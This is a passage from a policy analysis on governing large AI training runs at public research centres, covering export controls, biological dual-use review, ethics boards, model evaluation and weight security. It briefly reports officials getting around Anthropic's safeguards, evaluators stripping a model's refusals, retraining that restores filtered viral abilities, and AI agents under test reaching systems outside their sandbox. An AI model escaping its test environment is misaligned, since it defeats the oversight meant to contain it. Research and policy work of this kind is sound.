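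The US blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

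The legal basis for the controls is unclear, because the public accounts rest mainly on Anthropic's statement and officials' remarks to reporters. The most likely basis is BIS's power to notify an individual exporter that it needs a license. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" (Egan, 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

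A university or laboratory that offered a powerful model as an online service could receive a similar order. The institution might be able to keep serving Americans, because public centers usually know more about their users than a company with millions of customers does. If it had already published the weights, an order would achieve very little.

### Remote use of advanced chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the restrictions a year later, and has since partly relaxed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips.

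Until November 2026, a Chinese organization that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

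The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to export advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will supply a significant volume of computing to an organization headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the center starts supplying such an organization after the chips have arrived. Centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

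Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. So would 300 of the newer chips expected in Argonne's Solstice. At 40% utilization, 750 of the older chips would need about 386 days to reach the EU's line of 10^25 operations.

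The Apertus team used far more than 750 chips on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. If the Swiss center gave a university in Beijing a similar share of the machine, it might need a US license even if no American was involved. The license requirement refers to an "entity", which probably includes a university, although some of the rule's text refers to "companies".

The rule doesn't seem to cover a center in the United States whose chips have never left the country, because it applies only when chips are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Among public centers, it therefore mostly affects those abroad, although few of them are likely to give a Chinese institution that much computing time.

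### Students, collaborators and consortia

#### A foreign doctoral student on a university cluster

When a Chinese citizen on a student visa trains a language model on a university cluster in the United States, nobody exports the chips, because they stay where they are. Running jobs doesn't usually reveal controlled technology either. For most items on the control list, information counts as technology for "use" only if it covers all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and a student who submits jobs learns only about operation.

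BIS also left deemed exports out of its 2022 controls on advanced chips. In 2023, it asked for comments on that choice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. If the team intends to publish the model, the student's own work is fundamental research.

But if a chipmaker has given the center confidential source code to help it tune the machine, the university might need a license before showing that code to the student. The exception for US universities in eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* covers only their "bona fide and full time regular employees", and a student on a stipend may not qualify. Keeping the code in a separate project that the student can't open would avoid the problem.

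#### A collaborator abroad who logs in remotely

A scientist in São Paulo could run jobs on the same cluster without an export taking place, because the cluster would supply only computing capacity. BIS has taken a similar view of ordinary commercial software on a US server. Foreigners may use it remotely if they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology.

Downloading a file is an export, so the files a scientist can access matter more than the login itself. If a file contains weights that the team will publish, the research exclusion applies and the scientist needs no license. If it contains a company's confidential code, the center has to check the control list.

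The scientist's location and purpose can still matter. Treasury Department sanctions may prohibit providing a computing service to someone in Iran, whether or not anything is exported. The EAR also restrict Americans from supporting foreign work on weapons of mass destruction, even when no controlled item is transferred.

#### Weights that anyone can download

Posting weights on a public website normally counts as publishing them under export rules, so the center needs no export license even if a foreign military laboratory downloads them. The rules also require that people be free to pass the material on, which Apertus's permissive license allows.

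If a center approves each researcher and forbids them to share the weights, the weights remain unpublished under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A license that let anyone download the model but limited its use to research would be harder to classify, because the EAR's definition of "published" concerns limits on dissemination rather than use.

#### A consortium that shares unpublished weights

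If universities in Illinois, Zurich and Beijing train a model together and all intend to publish the weights, the checkpoints they exchange before release are results of fundamental research and can cross borders without a license.

If the partners instead promise a company exclusive use of the final weights, the weights become subject to the EAR. Sending EAR99 weights from Illinois to Zurich normally wouldn't require a license, but sending them to a Beijing partner on the Entity List probably would. US law would still apply if the Swiss team forwarded the weights. The partners should therefore agree in writing on what they will publish before they exchange any files.

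European partners also have to consider EU export law, which exempts "basic scientific research" from its controls on listed technology. The law defines this as work aimed mainly at new knowledge rather than a specific practical goal, so a project to build a translation model might not qualify. That would matter only if the model contained technology on the EU's control list.

### When a safety limit removes the research exclusion

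If a host center awards computing time on the condition that the team keep its weights private until the model passes safety tests, the team may have accepted a publication restriction. That restriction could take the weights outside the research exclusion from export controls.

The EAR allow some reviews before publication. A university can delay release briefly to protect a patent, and a sponsor can check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information. A federal agency or federally funded research center can review the work of its own scientists. This last provision would probably let Argonne test a model its staff had trained. It may not cover a university team that uses Argonne's machine, and it doesn't cover a university or state consortium that hosts someone else's project.

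A lot depends on whether the restriction exists for "national security reasons". Toxic language clearly isn't such a reason for delaying a model's release, but the risk that the model might help someone make a biological weapon could be. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research Overview* describes a broader test, under which university research stops being fundamental if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication". A compliance office that followed this test would probably advise against the center's condition.

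The loss may be smaller than it appears. Research counts as intended for publication "to the extent" that the researchers are free to publish it, so a restriction on the weights shouldn't change the status of the paper or the code. The weights regain their status once the restriction ends. Until then, if the weights are EAR99, most foreign students and partners can work with them without a license.

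The difficult case is a biology model that fails its tests. The center would then keep the weights private permanently, and they might contain technology on the control list. A foreign student who had helped train the model could suddenly need a license to continue working on it. Requiring a license might be sensible for security, but the student would already have had access for months.

The rules also give teams a reason to publish untested models. A team has no further export duties for a model it has published, but may acquire some if it withholds the model for safety. Few scientists would probably release something dangerous to avoid paperwork. A university is more likely to refuse the safety condition at the start, since universities often reject publication limits so that foreign students can take part in any project.

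A university could avoid much of the problem by volunteering for US government review. The EAR treat research under such a review as intended for publication if the eventual release complies with the review. The EAR have long treated government reviews favorably. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes an official answer that a researcher's paper was outside the EAR even though an Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The researcher could still have faced penalties under other laws for publishing without clearance.

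BIS could also add a short safety review to the list of permitted reviews. Until it does, a host center could ask the bureau for an advisory opinion on a standard clause for its awards. The clause should set an end date for the tests and restrict publication of only the weights.

### Foreign nationals at the national laboratories

The national laboratories restrict access even to work that the EAR exclude. A Department of Energy order requires approval before a foreign national can enter a laboratory's non-public areas or use its unclassified information and technology. Citizens of some countries face further background checks. The department also bars its own and its contractors' employees from joining talent-recruitment programs run by governments it considers a risk, including China's.

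The rules are stricter at the weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Since April 2025, federal law has barred citizens of countries including China, Russia and Iran from their non-public areas unless the Department of Energy grants a waiver.

A Chinese physicist could therefore lawfully receive an unpublished result from Argonne's fundamental research and still not get an account on the machine that produced it. The approval is separate from the identity and export-control checks that Oak Ridge already makes before opening an account. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has a part on research security, so Congress may tighten access again.

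### The Chinese supercomputing centers on the Entity List

The United States also restricts some of China's public computing centers. In 2015 BIS put the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List because it believed their machines supported nuclear weapons work. It added the centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou in 2021, citing their links to the Chinese military.

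An American university needs a license to send any of these centers an item subject to the EAR, including ordinary EAR99 software. In October 2022 BIS extended the restrictions on these centers to many foreign-made products, including chips made with American technology. The relaxed policy on H200 chips changed only how officials review license applications for China, so exports to a listed center still require a license.

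Other controls apply to Chinese supercomputers whether or not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has listed their operators. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded rules from October 2022 that define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 10^17 operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A center that uses its machine only for weather forecasts can therefore face the same hardware restrictions as one that designs weapons.

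None of this prevents a listed center from downloading Apertus or any other published model, or scientists at an American university from reading the center's papers.

### Safety and the universities' objections

Export controls can keep a dangerous model, or the chips to train one, from a hostile government, but they don't require anyone to test the model. They also don't stop a US citizen from obtaining it at home and misusing it, and they don't cover risky models that come from abroad, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Anthropic restriction came closer to safety regulation, since officials imposed it over weak safeguards and lifted it after a review, but they published no standard that other developers could follow.

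Universities have long argued that the government should leave fundamental research open and classify the small part that needs protection. President Ronald Reagan adopted that principle in a 1985 directive, and the EAR's definition of fundamental research follows it. Universities also say that vague rules discourage foreign students and slow routine collaboration.

The dispute intensified in 2005, when BIS considered proposals from the Commerce Department's inspector general. One would have based deemed-export rules on a person's country of birth as well as current citizenship. Another would have treated instructions for only operating controlled equipment as technology for its "use". Universities warned that they would need licenses for foreign students to work with ordinary laboratory instruments. BIS dropped both proposals in 2006.

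The government replies that a ban on shipping equipment achieves little if a visitor can learn how to build it and take that knowledge home. It can also point out that the research exclusion already protects most academic work. The universities have the better argument about ordinary research results, which scientists elsewhere can often reproduce. The government's case is stronger for the unpublished weights of a dangerous model, because anyone who copies them gets the model's full abilities without learning how to build it.

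## Dual-use research review and AI models

Export controls limit who can receive a dangerous model, but they don't require anyone to decide whether a project should produce one. US agencies that fund biology research require a similar decision for some dual-use experiments, meaning experiments with a good purpose whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

No overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The partial exception is a program that controls who may possess certain dangerous microbes and toxins. Agencies instead require review mainly as a condition of their grants, so privately funded research generally isn't covered. A public university with federal biology grants has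 to review its work, while a company that takes no federal money doesn't, which is roughly the reverse of the state AI laws.

### How a laboratory experiment goes through review

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) sets out the process in the most detail. It covered an experiment only if it met three conditions. The experiment had to involve a microbe or toxin on a list that included the most dangerous human pathogens. Experts had to see more than a trivial chance of one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The results also had to be open to serious misuse with little or no modification. A stricter category covered work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

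Suppose a university team wanted to alter a listed virus to learn how it moves between species. The review would have gone like this:

1. The lead scientist compares the project with the lists and tells the funding agency about a possible match.
2. If the agency likes the science, it notifies the university, and a committee of at least five people decides whether the project is covered.
3. The committee and the scientist weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a mitigation plan, which also covers how the team will communicate its results.
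4. The agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks. For the stricter category, a panel from the wider department advises it first.

The experiment can't start until the agency approves the plan. If a project later becomes covered research, the scientist has to stop and go back to the committee.

Universities could give this job to their institutional biosafety committees, which already review genetic engineering to prevent accidents and infections. In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed that these committees oversee work with many more kinds of biohazard, but only "in laboratory settings" (NIH, 2026). Under this proposal, a team that trains a model on a supercomputer would still have no reason to approach them.

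### The rules since 2024

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new and more harmful properties. It also called for a revised or new policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

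The replacement arrived more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It drops the list of agents and covers any microbe or toxin that can cause harm. Agencies may not fund work that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes if the consequences for society could be severe. The outcomes largely resemble those in the 2024 policy. If a project merely could lead to one of them, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

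Before applying for federal money, scientists now have to state in writing whether their research might be covered. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If an answer is false, the institution can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years.

Much of this review system may not exist yet. The policy gave agencies until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance, and universities have until January 16, 2027, to form their committees. It isn't publicly clear whether the agencies met their two deadlines. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review process are in place. About 40 projects that stopped in 2025 remain paused, and roughly half of them are related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

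### What the rules say about computational work

The 2024 policy included voluntary guidance on computer models. It encouraged institutions to oversee research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a new biological agent or toxin, or of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The institution would consider whether the research should go ahead and how to share the results and datasets. The guidance applied regardless of who funded the research. The 2025 order doesn't mention computational work or AI.

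The 2026 policy tightens the rules for laboratories but loosens them, at least on paper, for AI models. If a team proposes to create or modify a biological agent that a computer helped design, the usual rules apply. Purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are countries, institutions and people that the government considers a risk, such as China. The policy also drops the voluntary guidance on models. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with an outright ban on funding.

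Research that is "not prohibited" could still be subject to review, but the review applies to research "with a biological agent", and a file of genetic sequences isn't one in any ordinary sense. The written statement covers more research than the review, because the policy defines life-science research to include genomics and bioinformatics. A scientist who wants federal money for a genomic model therefore has to sign the statement, but can truthfully answer "no" however capable the model might become.

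### Three models and the same rules

Suppose a university with federal biology grants trains three models on a public supercomputer. The first is a general language model, the second is a genomic model trained on public DNA sequences, and the third is that genomic model trained further on data about viruses that infect humans. All the partners are American, and nobody does any laboratory work.

| Model | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
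|---|---|---|
| General language model | Missed | Missed, and probably no written statement |
| Genomic model, public sequences | Missed, though voluntary guidance might apply | Written statement, but no review |
| Genomic model with added human-virus data | Missed by the binding rules, but a good fit for the voluntary guidance | Written statement, but no review |

The language model may have learned a lot of biology from its training text, but building it is computer science. Even if tests later showed that it gave a novice real help with a pathogen, neither policy would require a committee to review it.

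The virus model's exclusion is the hardest to justify. A cautious committee in 2024 might have decided that training on a listed virus's genome "involves" that virus. But the project still wouldn't have matched any of the listed outcomes, because they describe a changed pathogen and the project produces a better model.

Review would begin if the team planned to make one of the model's designs in a laboratory. It would also cover new experiments on dangerous viruses done to collect training data, but not the model trained on the results. A foreign partner can affect federal funding more than the subject does. Federal agencies could fund the virus model, but they couldn't fund a harmless model of rice genes if a Chinese university took part.

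These gaps follow from how the review works. It suits a project with one pathogen and one planned change, where experts can predict what might happen. But a model's abilities may become clear only after training, and its users may have no connection to the team that built it. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop on this problem. In announcing it, the National Academies said that dual-use policies typically focus on physical laboratory work and offer little help in judging computational studies.

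The 2026 policy defines an award as a provision of funds, so a grant of computing time on a machine like Frontier may not count as one. If the team's university receives federal life-science money, it has to check all its life-science research anyway, but a privately funded institute could use a public supercomputer without that check. The policy expressly covers scientists at the contractor-run national laboratories.

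### Evo 2 and the exclusion of viral data

Developers of biological models have mostly set their own limits. The best-known case is Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes its training on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. The larger version, with 40 billion parameters, took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the EU and state thresholds.

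Evo 2's developers planned to publish the model's weights, so they left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. This weakened the model on human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing biological AI models. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when the developers prompted it to write sequences for those viruses.

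Other teams have chosen different limits. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral and select-agent sequences from its training data, while the AlphaFold 3 web server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model deliberately trained on viruses to help scientists study them. Its developers judged the biosecurity risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. They published their reasoning, which the 2026 policy does not require, but they were assessing their own model.

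Evo 2's exclusion has been less effective against people who retrain the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested a smaller version of Evo 2 before and after further training, and found that some of the missing ability came back quickly. But no public version of Evo 2 was trained without the exclusion, so nobody can say exactly how much ability it removed.

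Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own protein models at several sizes, with and without viral data. The models trained without it did worse on viral proteins and about as well on everything else. The gap on viral proteins generally widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for a developer that wants a large model without this ability. But further training on viral data restored almost all of the ability. The cost of that training rose with model size but was still modest for the largest model.

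The tests measured how well models predict protein properties, which is far from making a dangerous virus. Undoing the filtering would also take suitable data and some skill. Even so, excluding data looks more like a sensible default than a lasting barrier. The same probably applies to language models, since Maiwald and colleagues calculate that the filtering described earlier would also be cheap to reverse.

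A team using a public center could therefore build the virus model in the example from published weights, with so little computing that no allocation program would look at the project closely.

### Proposals to review models as well

The simplest proposal is to make the 2024 guidance on models binding. An agency could do much of this by adding the question about pathogen data, suggested earlier for computing programs, to the written statement that scientists already sign. Any "yes" would go to the university's committee. This would catch the virus model but not the language model. It would also give the team behind the ordinary genomic model a reason to copy Evo 2's exclusion, since they could then answer "no".

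*The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes evaluating a biological model during an embargo, after training and before release. The advantage is that evaluators can test what the model can actually do. They would also have to consider what it could do with more data. The results on Evo 2 and the protein models suggest that this matters a great deal, because a model that looks harmless at release may become harmful later.

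The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a separate report from the workshop's, puts more weight on data. It found that AI tools could already design simpler things such as toxins but couldn't design a new virus, largely because the data to train such a tool didn't exist. It recommended that the government watch for new datasets and then for the abilities they might make possible. Part of the assessment was outdated by September 2025, when scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. The advice about data still seems sound, and funders can act on it early because they often pay for a dataset before anyone trains a model on it.

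Another approach is to check what people build with AI models rather than review the models themselves. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model produced the design. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The government's new screening policy covers only federally funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Mandatory screening would probably prevent more harm than a university committee could, since it would also cover designs from private companies and from models already on the internet. But it can't stop a model from giving someone dangerous advice about a pathogen they already have.

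### Vagueness, delay and hacking

Even supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording of the 2026 policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that it could be too loose or too strict in practice, Huxiu reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage infectious-disease research in general. The wording would be a bigger problem for AI models. A scientist can usually say whether an experiment would make a virus spread more easily, but a model that helps design vaccines may also help someone get around them. "Directly enabling the design" of a pathogen is therefore a poor trigger for review on its own. A question about training data is much easier to answer, though it would also cover some harmless projects.

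Delay is a fair complaint too. The new review body should finish within 90 days where practicable, in addition to the time the university takes for its own assessment. Some of the paused tuberculosis projects have waited more than a year. A 90-day review could fit inside the five months that INCITE takes to choose its projects, but it is too long for a EuroHPC-style award that lasts only six months. Most models wouldn't need the full process if a university committee could clear the easy cases in a week or two, but the policy requires committee members to know the life sciences and doesn't require any of them to understand machine learning.

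The hardest objection to answer is that extending biological review to AI would address only one of the dangers. No comparable federal review requires universities to consider whether their computer-science research could help hackers. Modeling one on the biological review would be difficult because cybersecurity has no short list of dangerous agents, and the same program can find a flaw for an attacker or for someone trying to fix it. A general model could pass a biological review and still be very good at breaking into hospital computer systems. A review based on what a finished model can do in any subject would cover both dangers, but only if someone had the skill and authority to test the model.

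## Whether institutions can test, secure and stop a training run

A duty to test a model or guard its weights achieves little if nobody at the center can carry it out. An institution overseeing a large training run needs at least the ability to review the plan, test the model, protect the weights from theft and stop the run. Public institutions have some capacity for each, but they developed most of it for other purposes, such as protecting patients or keeping hackers out.

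### Why human-subjects boards rarely review model training

American universities already have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in studies and can approve a project, reject it or demand changes. But the boards assess only the effects on individuals in the study, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

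Institutional review boards apply a set of federal regulations called the Common Rule. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains why most AI research falls outside it. The rule covers only research about human subjects, so boards such as Stanford's decline to review studies of algorithms. It also directs boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so even a board with jurisdiction would have to ignore what other people might do with a finished model.

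Some training projects do go before an institutional review board. A project that trains a model on patients' records, like the one at the University of California, San Francisco, can fall under the Common Rule if the records identify people. The board would then ask about privacy and consent, but it would have no reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a poison.

An institutional review board is more likely to review a safety test than the model itself, because some tests involve human subjects. For example, researchers can measure a model's danger by giving novices access to it and seeing how far they get with a weapons-related task. Biosafety and dual-use committees don't review the model, since they cover laboratory work with microbes and toxins.

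### Stanford's second panel

Stanford created a separate panel in 2020, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider harm to society. The panel has power because the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) doesn't release a grant until the team has completed the review.

Each team submits a short statement with its proposal. The statement describes the project's most serious risks to society, the principles the team will follow to reduce them and how the research design applies those principles. HAI first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. Faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology then read the statements and can approve a project, send comments, ask for a conversation or, rarely, reject it.

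The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All the large projects and 29% of the smaller ones went through at least one round of feedback. When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These are the researchers' own opinions, and people who depend on a funder have a reason to speak favorably of its procedures.

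By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of HAI's projects, second only to bias, at 80%. One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realized that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. The team promised to explain the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel for help, and it developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

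This is good evidence that a university can get AI researchers to think about misuse before they start, but weaker evidence about frontier-scale training. The panel reads a plan and doesn't test the model, and a Stanford team that won time on Frontier without a grant from a participating funder wouldn't have to go through the review. The projects are also small. All the grants reviewed by late 2024 total roughly the cost of computing time for one 10^26 FLOP training run.

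The review still operates, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the review's recommendations among the selection criteria. Stanford HAI has also suggested a cheaper version for the National Science Foundation. Applicants already explain how their work could benefit society, so the foundation could ask about harm in the same place and add one or two specialists to its existing panels.

### China's ethics committees

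Chinese law requires some universities and research institutes to have ethics committees for AI. Ten Chinese agencies and institutions issued the general rules in 2023, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). A university, institute or company working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the institution and some with a background in ethics or law. Two-thirds of the members present must approve a project.

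In August 2025 China's government published draft rules specifically for AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* shows that the draft covered universities as well as companies. Ten government departments issued the final version on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ministry announced it on April 3.

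Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides an unofficial translation of the new rules and describes them as requiring an ethics committee at every institution that develops AI. The rules themselves seem narrower. They call for institutions to set up committees in line with the 2023 rules, so an institution whose AI work involves nothing sensitive may still not need one.

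Where the rules do apply, the project leader must describe the algorithm, data sources, planned tests and expected uses, and submit a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally decides within 30 days. It then checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or terminate it. An institution without a suitable committee can use an outside service center, and in May 2026 the ministry started a pilot program to develop these services, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026).

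Some projects also need a second review by an expert panel organized by the government. This requirement covers models that can influence public opinion, human-machine systems that strongly affect behavior or health, and highly autonomous decision-making in dangerous settings. When several institutions work together, the lead institution applies, which avoids some of the confusion in European consortia. Projects can skip the second review if they already need a government registration or approval that covers ethics.

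The list has no compute threshold and doesn't mention biological weapons or hacking. A large chatbot would probably qualify because it can influence opinion, while a specialized model of human viruses might not. According to CSET's summary, the 2025 draft is partly a check that AI doesn't undermine the "Communist Party-led social order", which is the kind of political use that critics of safety review at allocation programs fear. The rules give committees strong formal powers, but the rules alone don't establish whether a university's committee would stop one of the university's own prestigious projects.

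### The staff and knowledge that testing requires

Evaluators have to run a model to find out what it can do. They usually need machine-learning engineers to prepare a copy of the model and remove its tendency to refuse requests, and subject specialists to write realistic tasks and judge the answers. Tests of hacking ability also need isolated computers with safe targets to attack. Good isolation is essential. In July 2026, AI agents that a company was testing reached systems outside the test.

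Computing is the easy part of testing a model. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token, so a 100-billion-parameter model would need 2 × 10^20 FLOP to generate a billion tokens of answers. That is less than 0.002% of the computing needed to train the model of that size in the earlier Frontier example. Long agent tasks could take a hundred times as much computing and still add less than 0.2%.

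Evaluation staff cost much more. If a center hired ten evaluators at $250,000 each a year, including benefits and equipment, the team would cost $2.5 million a year, compared with about $14 million for the roughly 7 million chip-hours in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A project of that size could afford the team. But a center couldn't easily hire ten people for a single run and then dismiss them, so it would make more sense for several centers to share a permanent team. The Commerce Department's testing center, with a $10 million budget, would struggle to serve them all.

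Large universities already employ many of the necessary specialists, including microbiologists, chemists and computer-security researchers. The Swiss universities that developed Apertus ran their own safety tests. But a virologist who runs a laboratory and supervises doctoral students may not have two weeks to read a model's answers about viruses. Trials with novices take longer because evaluators have to recruit participants, get approval from a human-subjects board and compare the results with those of a group that didn't use the model.

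Nuclear weapons are the hardest subject for a university to test a model on. The evaluators need security clearances and rooms and computers approved for classified information, and many universities don't allow classified research on campus. A university would probably have to send its model to a national laboratory. The laboratory might be able to report only that the model had failed, because explaining the failure could reveal classified information. The university would then have to decide, without seeing the evidence, whether to stop a multimillion-dollar project.

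The national laboratories have that knowledge, but their access to experts doesn't guarantee that anyone will test a particular model. The Department of Energy's fact sheet on the Genesis Mission promises safety tests but doesn't give the number of evaluators, their budget or the name of any official who could act on a bad result.

### Securing weights on a shared machine

A public supercomputer is meant to serve outside users, who may work at hundreds of institutions, log in from their own laptops and run software they wrote themselves. A company, by contrast, can limit its training cluster to employees and require them to use computers it manages.

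*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) explains that a supercomputer is harder to protect than an office network because engineers design it for speed and many unrelated projects share its storage. On most systems, the operating system of each node (an individual computer within the machine) controls which files a user may open. Someone who takes over a node's operating system may therefore be able to read another project's files, including model weights.

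In spring 2026, several flaws in Linux, the operating system on nearly all supercomputers, made that kind of takeover possible by letting an ordinary user become an administrator. An attacker would first have to get inside a company's cluster, but at a public center thousands of people already have ordinary accounts, and stealing one student's login could be enough. *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026), from EGI, a European network of research computing sites, warned that instructions for using one of the flaws were public and very easy to follow.

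#### The attacks of May 2020

In 2020, attackers moved quickly between Europe's academic supercomputers by stealing SSH keys and passwords at one center and using them to enter the next. Scientists often log in with an SSH key, a secret file that replaces the password, and many have accounts at several centers.

The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, offline and had to replace every password and SSH key, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Centers in Munich, Dresden and Freiburg and the Swiss center that now runs Alps also reported incidents, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. Jülich, now the home of JUPITER, shut down three systems, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*.

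Investigators found software for mining cryptocurrency, which suggests that the attackers wanted the computing power. But James Davenport, a mathematician who led the response at the University of Bath, suggested six years later that the mining might have been camouflage. In his talk, *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) said that the public still didn't know how the attackers had gained administrator access. He also pointed out that a center can't tell whether users have protected the keys on their own computers with a passphrase, a weakness it can't easily fix.

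No public account of the 2020 attacks mentions stolen AI models, and few academic centers had any worth stealing. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that in April 2026 a hacker was trying to sell more than 10 petabytes of files, including secret defense documents. Experts believe the files came from the national supercomputing center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients. If the hacker's claim is true, the thief copied as much data as 50,000 sets of weights for a 100-billion-parameter model.

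#### How much protection different attackers call for

The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels for model weights, each corresponding to a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protection it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Good login security and regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, every copy tracked, outside security reviews |
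| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, with protection equal to that for top-secret information |

The experts mostly agreed on the lower security levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought that a company could protect its weights only by limiting access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level.

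An ordinary project on a public machine would probably have trouble meeting SL3. At Oak Ridge, for example, administrators can open any file, and researchers expect to download their own results. A center could give a sensitive project separate storage and let the team use its model only through a restricted program. That would slow the research, and scientists who need to study the model's internals would dislike it most.

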